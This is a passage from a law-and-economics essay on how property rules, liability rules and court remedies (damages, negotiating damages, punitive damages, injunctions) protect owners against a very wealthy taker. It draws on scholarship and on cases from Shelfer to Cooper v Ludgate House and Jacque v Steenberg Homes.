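Some holders would not sell at all. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (Choi, 2023) repeats the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy's example of two people stranded in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Whoever has the glass would not give it up for any sum of money. Under a property rule, the other person goes thirsty even if he has $100 billion. If he could take the water at a court-set price, he would drink it and the holder would have a claim for damages.

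The veto has its own drawback, since owners can hold out for too much and lose a sale that would have helped both sides. It also protects only what a person owns. Nozick notes that a wealthy enemy could buy all the land around a person and leave him with no way out except by trespassing. Every seller would have consented, and the victim would have kept his own plot. Nozick handles the case by limiting what people may acquire, since the victim's right to refuse offers does not help him.

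### Efficient in money, worse for people

Under the usual test, a change is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. In practice, analysts usually add up what people would pay for a change, or to avoid it. But economists have traditionally wanted to maximise the sum of people's utilities, as Liscow (2014) explains in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*. The two measures can lead to different conclusions because an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the wealthy, as Sunstein (2007) puts it in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*.

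Suppose the owner of the $400,000 house also has $500,000 in savings, and her utility is also logarithmic. Since her minimum price is $500,000, the house gives her 0.69 units of utility. The taker has $100 billion and values the house at $50 million. The table shows how the transfer changes each person's utility at three prices.

| What the taker pays | Gain in money terms | Owner's utility | Taker's utility |
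|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000, set by the court | $49.5 million | −0.105 | +0.000496 |
| $500,000, exact compensation | $49.5 million | 0 | +0.000495 |
| $25.25 million, agreed by both | $49.5 million | +3.25 | +0.000248 |

The three transfers are equally efficient in money terms, because the price only moves dollars from one person to the other. But the first clearly lowers total utility. The owner loses more than 200 times as much utility as the taker gains, although the taker could have covered her $100,000 shortfall with a millionth of his fortune. Total utility rises very slightly with exact compensation and much more with the bargain.

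The result depends on the difference in wealth between the taker and the owner. If the owner also had $100 billion and the same minimum price of $500,000, total utility would rise by nearly the same small amount in all three cases. The result also depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, which many economists are reluctant to do.

Liscow (2018) argues against the money test in public policy. In one of his examples, Richtown and Poortown have equal populations and equally dirty air, but people have incomes of $9 in Richtown and $1 in Poortown. A policymaker has ten units of clean air to hand out. By Liscow's calculation, the efficient choice is to give all ten to Richtown, whose residents would pay more for them, which produces a total utility of 2.00 on his scale. Giving each town five units produces 2.51. A person who did not know which town she would live in would give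 up 45 per cent of her income to have the even split.

Liscow's main complaint is that the residents of Richtown pay nothing for their clean air. He calls such policies "rich-biased" and thinks they are very common, because the rich would pay more for almost anything. The complaint applies less to a take-and-pay rule, because the taker must actually pay. If the price covers the holder's full loss, she is no worse off. The complaint still applies to any part of her loss that the price leaves out, and to a court or legislature that approves a taking because a rich man's $50 million far exceeds an owner's $500,000.

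Choi defends the money test against the charge of bias. One of his examples is a public park that the rich enjoy more than the poor. If the rich also pay most of the taxes that fund it, the park may still be a good deal for the poor. Choi acknowledges that this reply does not work for legal rules, which need no public funding. For those, he argues that Liscow's definition of bias is too broad. A law that makes arsonists pay for whatever they burn would count as rich-biased simply because the rich have more property to burn, yet most people would call that law neutral. He also asks why anyone who wants more redistribution should be content with neutral rules instead of rules that favour the poor.

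Both points are fair, but they concern the word "bias" and do not show that the money test tracks welfare. Choi does not claim that it always does. He describes it as a rough but workable stand-in for welfare, which nobody can observe directly, and says that people should discard it where it fails at that. Posner, who once defended maximising wealth as a goal in itself, later treated it as a means to welfare too. The stand-in works tolerably well when the people on both sides have similar amounts of money, or when both care only about profit. It works worst when one of them has $100 billion and the other has a house. Defenders of the test can answer that the government should correct the distribution of wealth through taxes and leave the rule alone, but that helps the owner only if the government does so.

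## What happens to the price when one actor takes a great deal?

A court can value one house by looking up what similar houses nearby have sold for. This works fairly well for a single taking, because taking one house hardly changes the local market. But a taker with $100 billion, who barely notices the price of one house, has little reason to stop there. If he takes a thousand, past sale prices are a poor measure of what most of the owners lose, and the compensation may no longer be enough to buy a similar house.

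### The price of the most willing sellers

Most houses are not for sale at any given time, so the market price reflects the few owners who are ready to move. Suppose a town has 1,000 similar homes, and the owners' minimum prices are evenly spread from $300,000 to $900,000, about $600 apart. If about fifty buyers come along in a normal year, the market price will settle near $330,000, which fifty owners would accept and the other 950 would refuse.

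Someone who wants to buy n homes, and offers everyone the same price, has to satisfy the nth owner:

price = $300,000 + $600 × n

| Homes acquired | Price needed for consent | Cost of buying | Cost of taking at $330,000 | Saving from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $330,000 | $16.5 million | $16.5 million | none |
| 100 | $360,000 | $36 million | $33 million | $3 million |
| 500 | $600,000 | $300 million | $165 million | $135 million |
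| 1,000 | $900,000 | $900 million | $330 million | $570 million |

The saving on n homes is $600 × n × (n − 50), so when n is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the saving. This happens because a buyer who raises the offer to win over one more owner has to pay all the others the higher price too. The 501st home would add $900,600 to the buyer's bill, with $600,600 going to its owner and another $600 to each of the other 500. A taker would pay $330,000 for it, the same as for the first.

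A buyer who knew every owner's minimum price, and paid each owner exactly that, would spend $600 million on the whole town. Taking would still cost $270 million less, and the owners would bear that amount as an uncompensated loss. The remaining $300 million of the saving is the gain that owners would have made from selling at a single price of $900,000.

These figures depend on how much the owners' minimum prices vary. If those prices ran only from $325,000 to $345,000, buying the whole town would cost $345 million, and taking it would save little. Minimum prices probably vary much more for homes than for goods in a warehouse.

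They also depend on the market price being far below the average owner's minimum. Hylton (2006), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, assumes otherwise in an example where bicycles sell for $75, half the owners value theirs at $85, and the other half at $65. A court that always awards $75 underpays half the owners and overpays the other half, but it is right on average. But Krauss's point about owners who choose not to sell applies here too, because many of those who value their bicycles at $65 would already have sold them. In the town, the average minimum price is $600,000, and a taker who acquires every home at $330,000 underpays 95 per cent of the owners.

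### Is there a case for taking in bulk?

The need for many sellers is also the usual argument for forcing owners to sell. Shavell (2007), in *Eminent Domain Versus Government Purchase of Land Given Imperfect Information*, models a government that needs every parcel on a site, does not know what the owners would accept, and makes them all the same offer. In the town above, 95 per cent of owners would accept $870,000. If a project needs one home, chosen at random, the chance that this offer succeeds is 95 per cent. If it needs ten homes, the chance that every owner accepts is about 60 per cent, and if it needs a hundred, about 0.6 per cent.

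Shavell proves that in his model the chance of buying the whole site approaches zero as the number of owners grows, even if the government chooses the best possible offer. He calls the problem "honest holdout" because these owners refuse an offer that really is too low for them, whereas the holdouts in Calabresi and Melamed's park example were bluffing. The result still holds if the site could be anywhere in a region, as long as the parcels have to adjoin. It no longer holds if the parcels can be scattered, because the government can then buy only from willing owners.

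This argument would help a very rich private taker only in some cases. An actor that wants a thousand homes as an investment can buy them wherever people are willing to sell. One that needs a whole town has a better argument. But Shavell's result also depends on public money being costly to raise, because taxes are expensive to collect and discourage useful activity. He notes that without this cost, purchase would always be the better policy, because the government could keep raising its offer. An actor that can pay $900 million from its own fortune does not need taxes, so it has a weaker case for compulsion than a city does.

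The model also assumes that compensation equals the average owner's valuation, which would be $600,000 in the town and is more than courts usually award. The government in the model takes the land only if the public benefit is large enough to justify the owners' expected loss. A private taker who had to pay only $330,000 per home would take the town if it were worth $400 million to him, even though its owners value it at $600 million.

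Munch (1976) concludes from a theoretical analysis in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* that, contrary to the general assumption, eminent domain is not necessarily more efficient than the free market for combining many adjoining parcels of land.

### When the money no longer buys a replacement

Compensation in money depends on the holder being able to spend it on a substitute. If the government takes one house in the town for $330,000, its owner can buy one of the fifty on the market. She may miss her garden, but she will have somewhere similar to live. If someone takes all 1,000 houses, none will be left for sale in the town, and all the families will be looking for homes elsewhere at the same time.

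Suppose the displaced families are the only buyers in an identical town next door. Only fifty of its owners would sell for $330,000. For 400 of the families to find homes there, the price would have to rise to $540,000, which is $210,000 more than each family received. The people who sold to them would then need homes too. So a sum that fully compensates one family may be far too little for a thousand families, even if they all value their houses at the market price.

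The problem is less serious for things that people can make more of. If someone took a thousand ordinary cars, manufacturers would build replacements. Builders can also build new houses, but that takes years, and nobody can make more land within walking distance of a particular school or harbour.

A court could award the cost of a replacement, but the Supreme Court refused to do this for the Lutheran summer camps. American courts also generally disregard any rise in value caused by the project for which the land is taken, so the taker's demand does not push up the price. This rule sensibly stops owners from charging the public for value that the public project created. But when one actor takes most of a market, the rule keeps the price at a level where nobody can now buy. The court will also find fewer and fewer voluntary sales to use as a guide.

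Bell and Parchomovsky (2007), in *Taking Compensation Private*, regard compensation as the only meaningful limit left on eminent domain in the United States, because courts interpret "public use" so broadly. If that is right, owners have little other protection when the price is wrong. Lehavi and Licht (2007), in *Eminent Domain, Inc.*, think large for-profit developments often leave landowners undercompensated. They would keep the taking compulsory but let a market determine the compensation, through a special-purpose development company. This could give owners part of the project's gains, although a share in a shopping centre would not replace a lost home.

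### Why possessions get stronger protection

The discussion so far has involved only one taker. If anyone could take a house at the official price, a displaced family could take one from its neighbours, who could then take another. *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) tries to explain why the law often lets people pollute or drive if they pay for the harm, but generally does not let them take each other's possessions on the same terms.

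Kaplow and Shavell do not think that ease of bargaining is enough to explain why property rules protect possessions. In Hylton's summary of their argument, a liability rule works well when people cannot bargain, even if the court knows only the average harm. If people can bargain and know exactly what the other side would accept, a property rule and a liability rule lead to the same outcome. If they can bargain but are unsure what the other side would accept, neither rule is always better. Kaplow and Shavell therefore base the case for protecting possessions on what would happen if people were free to take them.

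If a car is worth at least $100 to each of two people and the official price is $75, each has a reason to keep taking it from the other, and Kaplow and Shavell expect the contest to end in the use of force. The law could stop the cycle by applying a liability rule to the first taking and then protecting the taker with a property rule. This would greatly benefit a very rich taker, who could take from everyone else while being protected from takings himself.

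The owner would also have to pay off every possible taker. Kaplow and Shavell argue that doing so would be irrational, so if the court sets the price too low, the car will go to someone who values it less than the owner does.

Errors in the price also do more harm when the taker can choose what to take. Unlike a careless driver, who does not pick his victims by how much a court would undervalue their injuries, a taker of paintings can pick the ones the court undervalues. If the court's price is $10,000 and half the paintings are worth $8,000 and half $12,000, the price is right on average, but he will take only the $12,000 paintings and make $2,000 on each. A very rich actor could hire people to search for such errors across a whole country.

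Hylton adds that owners would invest less in their property and not plan as far ahead. He therefore agrees with Calabresi and Melamed that property rules are preferable when bargaining is easy.

### Does the owner keep it by paying people off?

Bar-Gill and Persico (2016), in *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights*, dispute the argument about many takers. They point out that whoever takes the car can lose it to the next taker, which makes taking it less attractive. Kaplow and Shavell had acknowledged this in a footnote.

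In their example, an asset lasts for two periods. It is worth 10 per period to its owner, 8 to a taker who arrives in the first period and 7 to another who arrives in the second. Either taker may take it by paying 3, and the takers have all the bargaining power.

In the second period, the taker would gain 7 − 3 = 4 by taking the asset. But the owner would lose 10 − 3 = 7, so the taker will prefer to demand 7 in return for not taking it. This leaves the owner with 3 for the second period.

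In the first period, keeping the asset is therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13 to the owner, and losing it would bring her 3. The first taker can demand the difference of 10. Taking the asset would earn him only 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, so he too accepts payment and leaves. The asset stays with the person who values it most, which is efficient.

But this result is not reassuring for anyone who cares about who ends up with the wealth. The owner has paid 17 to keep an asset worth 20 to her over the two periods. She is left with 3, exactly what she would have received if the first taker had taken it.

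Such payments do occur. Bar-Gill and Persico compare them to deals in which drug companies with vulnerable patents pay generic drug makers to stay out of the market. One deal they list, from 2008, delayed generic competition for AstraZeneca's Nexium by 6.1 years. Nexium had annual sales of $5.6 billion.

Their general result holds only if the people who value an asset most are not at too great a disadvantage in bargaining or compensation, and if the state enforces the agreements. Even then, it protects an owner's possession only against takers who would pay less for the asset than she would. If a man with $100 billion would pay $50 million for her house, she cannot afford to buy him off, and it is efficient for him to get the house if value is measured by willingness to pay.

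In *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart object instead that Kaplow and Shavell compared good property rules with badly designed liability rules, which used inefficient damages and let the wrong party decide. They find that with better damages, liability rules outperform property rules in all of Kaplow and Shavell's examples. The objection is persuasive if courts can determine those damages, but this is much harder after one actor has taken most of the comparable property.

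### Letting the owner take it back

In *Legal Entitlements as Auctions*, Ayres and Balkin (1996) treat a liability rule as an option to take something at a fixed price, and a property rule as an option with a price so high that almost nobody would use it. They suggest allowing retaking, where the original holder could have an option to take the thing back at a higher price, and the taker an option to take it again at a higher price still. Most scholars assume that the taking ends after the first option is used.

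Rising prices would end the cycle that worried Kaplow and Shavell. If a car is worth $110 to one person and $100 to the other, and the price goes from $75 to $90 to $105, the second person will eventually give up. The process works like an auction, except that the bidders pay each other instead of a third party. This helps when neither side knows how much the other values the thing, because each side's willingness to continue reveals it. Ayres and Balkin find that allowing these extra rounds is more efficient than an ordinary liability rule if bargaining is impossible and takings cost nothing to administer.

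Kaplow and Shavell also objected that some things can't be taken back, such as a clean river after someone has polluted it. Ayres and Balkin reply that this is true only of past harm. A court could forbid future pollution, lift the ban if the factory pays, and restore it if the neighbours then pay more. The reply does not help an owner whose house the taker has already demolished.

The outcome changes if one bidder has far more money. In the earlier example, the owner has $500,000 in savings and would sell her house for $500,000, and the man would pay $50 million for it. Suppose the price starts at $400,000 and rises by $100,000 each round.

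| Round | Who takes the house | Price paid to the other side | Owner's money gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rich taker | $400,000 | +$400,000 |
| 2 | Owner | $500,000 | −$100,000 |
| 3 | Rich taker | $600,000 | +$500,000 |
| 4 | Owner | $700,000 | −$200,000 |
| 5 | Rich taker | $800,000 | +$600,000 |

Each time the owner retakes the house, she must add another $100,000 of her own, so she can do it five times before her savings run out. The rich man then takes it for the last time at $1.4 million, and she has gained $900,000 overall. This is much more than the $400,000 she would get under an ordinary liability rule, but far less than the $25.25 million she might have negotiated if he had needed her consent.

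The strategy is also dangerous for her. From the second retaking on, she gives up more than the house is worth to her, hoping he will take it again. If he stops after her fifth retaking, she has her house but no savings. He runs no comparable risk, since $1.4 million is 0.0014 per cent of his fortune. A cautious owner would probably stop early and accept less.

The auction only shows who will pay more, given some initial distribution of wealth. Economists usually measure value this way, as Krier and Schwab (1995) note in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*. An ordinary owner bidding against someone with $100 billion will almost always lose.

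The proposal could still help in the town with 1,000 homes. A taker who wanted all of them would face 1,000 separate auctions, and the owners who cared most could make him pay more. This would restore part of the rising price he would face as a buyer, at least where the owners had savings to bid with.

### Arguing about the price in court

A taker can also influence the price through litigation. Suppose it offers every owner in the town $330,000, and one of them has good evidence that a jury would award $360,000. If a trial would cost her $40,000, she will accept the offer. The taker has the same dispute with 1,000 owners, so it has $30 million at stake and could spend $2 million on appraisers and lawyers at a cost of only $2,000 per home.

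The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic account of this kind of imbalance in 1974. In *Afterword*, he explains that he divided the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who use the courts only occasionally, and "repeat players", who have many similar cases. Repeat players are often large organisations that know the procedures, have experts at hand and can risk losing a case. They can also settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable rule. An owner who will go to court once in her life cares only about her own award, but a taker with 999 more cases will pay a great deal for a ruling that lowers the awards in all of them.

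Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call Galanter's article perhaps the most influential ever published on law and society, and researchers have often tested it. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, studies of American trial courts have found that richer parties tend to win more. Governments have generally been more successful than businesses and other organisations, which have been more successful than individuals.

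Win rates are an imperfect test because if repeat players settle their weak cases, they will win more of the cases that remain, even before fair judges. Win rates also leave out the owner who accepts $330,000 because she can't afford a trial. *A Classic at 25*, a later assessment of Galanter's article, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. For takings, Munch found that the prices paid may differ systematically from fair market value, depending on each side's litigation costs.

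According to Advicenow's summary of *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter thought the most promising of the reforms he considered was to organise weaker parties into groups that could act together. A class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together, can do this. The 1,000 owners would together have $30 million at stake, as much as the taker, and could share the cost of experts. But houses differ, and a court may insist on valuing each one separately.

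Contingency fees let an owner hire a lawyer who is paid only out of what the owner wins. They work best for large claims. If a trial costs $40,000 and wins the owner an extra $30,000, a lawyer who gets a third of that earns only $10,000, so few lawyers would take the case unless they could combine it with others.

Rules about who pays legal costs can help more. In the United States each side normally pays its own, but some states make the taker pay the owner's costs if the final award is sufficiently above the taker's offer. The owner could then go to trial and keep the whole $30,000. A rule that the loser always pays could hurt owners instead, because an owner who lost might owe the fees of the taker's very expensive legal team. Even an owner who wins and has all her costs paid receives only the market value.

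## Do courts let a wrongdoer keep what it took by paying damages?

A very rich actor could put up a tower that blocks a neighbour's light, or drive across a field without permission, even if no law allows it, and leave the owner to sue. If the court awards only damages, the wrongdoer keeps what it took and pays a court-set price, as it would under a take-and-pay rule. How well a property rule protects an owner therefore depends on what judges do after somebody breaks it.

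English and American judges have worried since the nineteenth century that a wrongdoer could keep what it took by paying damages. They have also worried that an owner who can stop a valuable project will demand a fortune to let it go ahead.

### The power to award damages instead

In England, the common law courts once awarded damages for past harm, while the Court of Chancery could order a person to stop. Palmer and Pontin, in *Injunctions Through the Lens of Nuisance*, trace the injunction to the years after the Black Death, when courts wanted to make the upper classes obey property law. Financial penalties had little effect on people that powerful, and Palmer and Pontin think this is still true.

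In 1858 Parliament passed Lord Cairns' Act, which let the Court of Chancery award damages as well as an injunction, or in place of one. Holland (2015) explains in *Remedies After Coventry v Lawrence* that damages in place of an injunction must also cover future harm, because the judge who refuses the injunction expects the wrong to continue. English courts still have this power under section 50 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, so a judge can turn a property rule into a liability rule during a lawsuit.

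Factories and public utilities asked judges to award damages instead of injunctions. When a landowner sued over Birmingham's sewage, the town's lawyers predicted that an injunction would turn Birmingham into "one vast cesspool" and spread plague along the valley. The judge granted the injunction but suspended it for five years. The court kept renewing the suspension while the town worked out how to treat its sewage, which took 37 years and cost about £500,000. Palmer and Pontin point out that Birmingham never had to stop using its drains and that the river became cleaner, though they acknowledge that other historians doubt the money was well spent.

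Courts feared extortion just as early. In *Isenberg v East India House Estate Co* (1863), a new building blocked a neighbour's light. Lord Westbury refused to make the owners pull part of it down, because this would deliver them to the neighbour "bound hand and foot" and expose them to any demand he made. Lord Westbury instead ordered an inquiry into the damage.

### "Able and willing to pay"

The leading case for more than a century was *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Company* (1895). Vibrations from an electricity company's machinery were damaging a pub. The trial judge awarded damages, partly because closing the works would have hurt the public, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and granted an injunction.

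Lord Justice Lindley wrote that Chancery judges had always refused to let a wrong continue merely because the wrongdoer was "able and willing to pay" for the harm. He applied this even to wrongdoers that supplied the public with gas, water or electricity. He thought that only Parliament could authorise anyone to take another person's property for money, and that judges should award damages in place of an injunction only in very exceptional circumstances.

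Lord Justice A. L. Smith turned this into a working rule. A judge could award damages instead of an injunction if four conditions held:

- the injury to the claimant's rights was small;
- it was possible to estimate the injury in money;
- a small payment would be adequate compensation;
- an injunction would be oppressive to the defendant.

Even then, a defendant could lose the benefit of the rule if he had rushed construction to avoid an injunction or had recklessly disregarded the claimant's rights.

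The first three conditions concern only the claimant. Smith said that a £15 injury to the light of a cottage might be considerable, while one ten times as large might be trivial for a warehouse. Wealth gives a defendant no advantage under this rule. If the harm to the cottage is considerable, he cannot avoid an injunction by paying damages, however much the injunction would cost him.

In *Cowper v Laidler* (1903), Mr Justice Buckley said that courts had affirmed "over and over again" that a defendant must not use the courts' power to award damages to buy a neighbour's right against the neighbour's will. A year later, in *Colls v Home and Colonial Stores*, Lord Macnaghten agreed that nobody should have to part with property without an Act of Parliament, but he also warned courts not to let a claim over blocked light become "a means of extorting money". He thought a defendant who had been high-handed,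 or had tried to gain an advantage over his neighbour by acting first, should face an injunction. He leaned towards damages where the law was in real doubt and the defendant had acted fairly.

### How the rule loosened

In *Jaggard v Sawyer* (1994), a couple on a cul-de-sac in Dorset built a second house beside their own, reachable only by a private road that belonged partly to their neighbours. They also broke a promise, binding on their land, to keep part of it as a garden. According to Estates Gazette's *Jaggard v Sawyer and another*, correspondence with the county surveyor had led them to believe that the road was public. By the time a neighbour sued, the walls and roof were well advanced, and she did not ask for a temporary order to halt the work.

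An injunction would have left the new house with no access. The county court judge refused one and instead based damages on what the couple should have been prepared to pay for permission. He put this at £6,250 for all nine residents and awarded the claimant a ninth, £694.44. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

Lord Justice Millett described a range of cases. At one end, a builder acts openly and in ignorance of his neighbour's rights, and an injunction would leave him at the neighbour's mercy. At the other, a builder knows he is infringing those rights and rushes the work so that the building is finished before a judge hears the case. Millett thought most cases fall in between. He also acknowledged that a court that refuses an injunction in effect authorises the wrong to continue.

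Judges then became stricter for a while. In *Regan v Paul Properties* (2006), the Court of Appeal stopped a penthouse in Brighton that would have darkened a flat across the street, although the trial judge had valued the harm at only £5,000. In 2010 another judge ordered the owner of a completed commercial building to remove parts of its top two floors. Holland thinks these decisions restricted the courts too much, because the judges treated Smith's working rule as if it were a statute.

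In *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2014), the UK Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to award damages instead of an injunction. Two people had moved into a bungalow near a speedway stadium and a motocross track in Suffolk, and complained of the noise. The justices agreed that the noise was unlawful and restored an injunction limiting it, but left the injunction on hold because a fire had badly damaged the bungalow. They kept the injunction as the normal remedy and required the defendant to show why a court should not grant one. But they thought judges had been too ready to grant injunctions without considering damages, and allowed them to take account of the public interest, including any planning permission.

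The justices disagreed about how readily courts should award damages instead of an injunction. Palmer and Pontin report that Lord Sumption found the Victorian reasoning "unduly moralistic" and too harmful to third parties. With some support from Lord Clarke, he proposed making damages the normal remedy. Lord Mance thought the old approach especially suitable for people defending their homes. The justices also left open how to calculate damages, which matters a great deal to a claimant who is refused an injunction, because the court must then decide what her lost veto was worth.

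### A London office tower

A High Court judge had to answer both questions in *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025). A developer had built Arbor, a 19-storey office block near the Thames, as the first of eight large buildings on one site. Kevin Cooper, and Stephen and Jennifer Powell, owned flats nearby and said the block took their light.

Building Arbor was lawful at the time, because enough light still reached the flats across the rest of the site. In 2022, the local council used a statutory power that let the developer build the other towers even if they interfered with neighbours' light. The judge, Mr Justice Fancourt, held that he should disregard the light those towers would eventually block. Without that light, Arbor left too little for the Powells' living room and main bedroom, and for Cooper's main bedroom.

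The developer argued that the owners only wanted money. After hearing them cross-examined at length, Fancourt accepted that they wanted to keep their light, but he still refused the injunction. Demolishing Arbor would have cost £15 million to £20 million, and rebuilding it about £225 million. The developer would probably have got permission to build something just as tall, this time with the council's protection, so the owners might have gained nothing. Fancourt also gave weight to the tenants, the environmental damage and the value of the offices to the area.

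He rejected the developer's argument that it owed only the fall in the flats' market value. A right to light protects the enjoyment of a home, and some buyers do not care much about a dark bedroom, so the market price understates the loss. He awarded "negotiating damages", the sum that reasonable parties would have agreed in advance for permission to build. He said that if the law had allowed only market-value damages, there would have been a strong argument for granting the injunction.

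To set the damages, the judge imagined a negotiation in August 2019, just before the building rose above ground. Building Arbor to its full height made the land worth roughly £30 million more than building a version that did not infringe the owners' rights to light. He thought the developer would have agreed to spend 12.5 per cent of that gain, £3.75 million, on settling every objection. Six other properties had similar claims, so he provisionally allotted the two flats a third of this, £1.25 million, with £725,000 for the Powells and £525,000 for Cooper. He thought these sums were high for flats worth around £1 million each, and reduced them.

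| | The Powells | Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's offer before the lawsuit | £36,000 | £23,000 |
| Fall in the flat's market value | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Minimum the owners asked for at trial | £3 million | £3.37 million |
| Award | £500,000 | £350,000 |

Maitland Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* describes the awards as probably the highest negotiating damages ever in a case about light. Maitland's barristers acted for the owners and so had reason to emphasise the victory, but the awards were certainly far above the loss in market value. The two households together still received less than 3 per cent of the £30 million.

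The developer's conduct is the most worrying part of the case for anyone concerned about very rich takers. It first wrote to residents in 2017 but did not offer them money until November 2019, shortly after work above ground had begun. The judge, Fancourt, found that the timing was deliberate, and an executive testified that even an early threat of an injunction would not have stopped construction. But Fancourt found nothing unfair in this, mainly because the developer had believed, correctly until 2022, that Arbor alone harmed nobody's rights. He warned that the cost of demolition would not be a "trump card" for a developer who had acted cynically, so a taker who knew from the start that it was breaking the law would have a weaker case.

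### A cement plant and its neighbours

The best-known American example began near Albany, New York, where the Atlantic Cement Company opened one of the world's largest cement plants in 1962. Dust and blasting made life miserable for its neighbors. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1967), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, found that the plant was a nuisance even though Atlantic had installed the best dust controls available. The property of the eight groups of owners who sued had fallen in value from $346,000 to $161,000.

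The judge refused an injunction because he thought closing the plant, which had cost more than $40 million and paid substantial local taxes, would cause great public hardship. He awarded damages for past harm and put the permanent loss at $185,000, less than half a per cent of the cost of the plant. But Atlantic could settle claims for future harm by paying that sum only if the property owners agreed. Otherwise they could sue again as the harm continued.

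In 1970 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took away that choice. It ordered an injunction that would end as soon as Atlantic paid permanent damages. In 1913 the same court had ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a stream, although the harm to the farmer who sued was only about $100 a year. The majority in *Boomer* did not want to close a plant over a comparatively small loss. They also did not want to give Atlantic an 18-month deadline, because they thought no single company could be expected to solve the whole industry's dust problem in that time and the threat of closure would pressure Atlantic to pay whatever the neighbours asked. They thought having to pay permanent damages would encourage cement makers to find cleaner methods.

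Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the majority had licensed a continuing wrong by letting the company go on harming its neighbours for a fee. Once Atlantic had paid, he reasoned, it would have no further reason to reduce the dust. He also objected that the majority had given a private company something like the state's power to take property, for its own profit rather than for public use. He would have given Atlantic 18 months to stop the harm and imposed an injunction if it failed.

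Jasen was right about the incentive where these eight groups of owners were concerned, because a single payment for all future harm costs the same whether or not the plant becomes cleaner. The majority's argument is stronger for a company that has yet to build, since it can expect to pay less if it chooses a cleaner design. Neither opinion gave the owners a share of what the plant gained from their land, though a negotiating award like the one in *Cooper* might have.

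### A dollar's worth of harm

The trespass in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1997) was over in a day, so an injunction could not have undone it. Steenberg had to deliver a mobile home to a neighbour of the Jacques, who were retired farmers. The private road had a sharp bend and up to seven feet of snow on it, and the easiest route was across the Jacques' field. The company asked several times for permission, and the couple always refused. When the assistant manager asked how much money it would take, Harvey Jacque answered that it was not a question of money.

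The crew ploughed a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field. According to one employee, the assistant manager giggled when he heard about it. A sheriff's officer gave the assistant manager a $30 citation.

The crossing did no measurable damage. A jury awarded the Jacques $1 to recognize that Steenberg had violated their rights, and $100,000 in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge struck the $100,000 because Wisconsin law did not then allow punitive damages without a finding of actual loss, but the state supreme court restored it.

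The justices asked what would stop Steenberg from deciding that trespassing and paying the fine was more profitable than obeying the law. A company that delivers mobile homes would probably face the same choice again, and neither $30 nor $1 would influence it. They reasoned that punitive damages had to exceed the profit from the wrong to deter the company. They compared the $30 to the halfpenny in an English judge's example from 1814, in which a man walks up and down outside a gentleman's dining-room window, stares in at him, and then offers a halfpenny as the full value of the harm.

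On this view, the Jacques lost the power to say no. The justices wrote that a right is "hollow" if the legal system does not protect it well enough. They were also concerned that landowners who do not trust the courts may deal with trespassers themselves.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages, however, by forbidding "grossly excessive" awards. To decide whether an award is excessive, courts consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what other penalties the law provides. The maximum fine for this kind of trespass was $1,000, but the Wisconsin justices upheld punitive damages 100,000 times the $1 in nominal damages because they thought the $1 did not measure the real harm. They suggested that the same $100,000 might be excessive alongside a much larger award for actual loss. A taker that does obvious, measurable harm could therefore face proportionally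 smaller punitive damages than one whose harm is hard to measure.

### Which remedy would restrain a very rich taker?

The table compares most of the remedies on the facts of *Cooper*. The figures are approximate and cover both flats together. The last column assumes that the developer had a fortune of £100 billion.

| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Share of £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for lost market value | £80,000 | 0.00008% |
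| Negotiating damages, as awarded | £850,000 | 0.00085% |
| Surrender of the extra land value | £30 million | 0.03% |
| Demolition and rebuilding | nearly £250 million | 0.25% |

Negotiating damages give the holder more than market value, but they can't stop a taker who wants to go ahead. Under guidelines from an earlier case about light, which Fancourt quoted, judges should not set the award so high that the development would not have taken place. Judges using this method also assume that the holder was willing to sell at a proper price, even when the holder, like Cooper and the Powells, was not. The method works best when a valuer can calculate the taker's gain. If a billionaire blocks a window to improve his own view, there may be no profit to divide, and the suggested award under the same guidelines is a multiple of the damages for the holder's loss of enjoyment.

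A court can go further than damages by making the wrongdoer surrender its profits. A taker that cares only about money has no reason to break the law if it expects to lose the whole gain. But surrendering the gain leaves it no worse off than before, so if some victims never sue, breaking the law still pays on average. Losing the profits also does not deter a taker that wants the thing for its own sake.

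English judges are cautious about making wrongdoers give up their profits. In 2018, when a company sued a former director who had broken a promise not to compete with it, the UK Supreme Court limited the company to compensation for its own losses. Negotiating damages resemble this remedy because they depend partly on the wrongdoer's profit, but they have a different purpose. *Recovery of damages after Refusal of Injunction*, a digest of *Jaggard*, quotes Sir Thomas Bingham's explanation that judges look at profit to estimate what the defendant would have paid for permission, not to strip it of unjust gains.

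Punitive damages can make a wrongdoer worse off, which is why the Wisconsin justices relied on them. They work well against a business like Steenberg, whose profit on one delivery must have been far below $100,000. The same award would cost someone with $100 billion a millionth of his fortune. To deter him, a jury would have to award more than the crossing was worth to him. He might be willing to pay an enormous sum just to avoid a detour, and the constitutional limits might not allow an award that large.

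An injunction does not depend on anyone's estimate of what the taker would pay. If he disobeys it, he is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine him, seize his assets or send him to prison. A very rich taker might treat a fine as one more price, but he can't pay someone else to serve his prison sentence. If the wrongdoer is a company, the court can also punish directors responsible for the disobedience.

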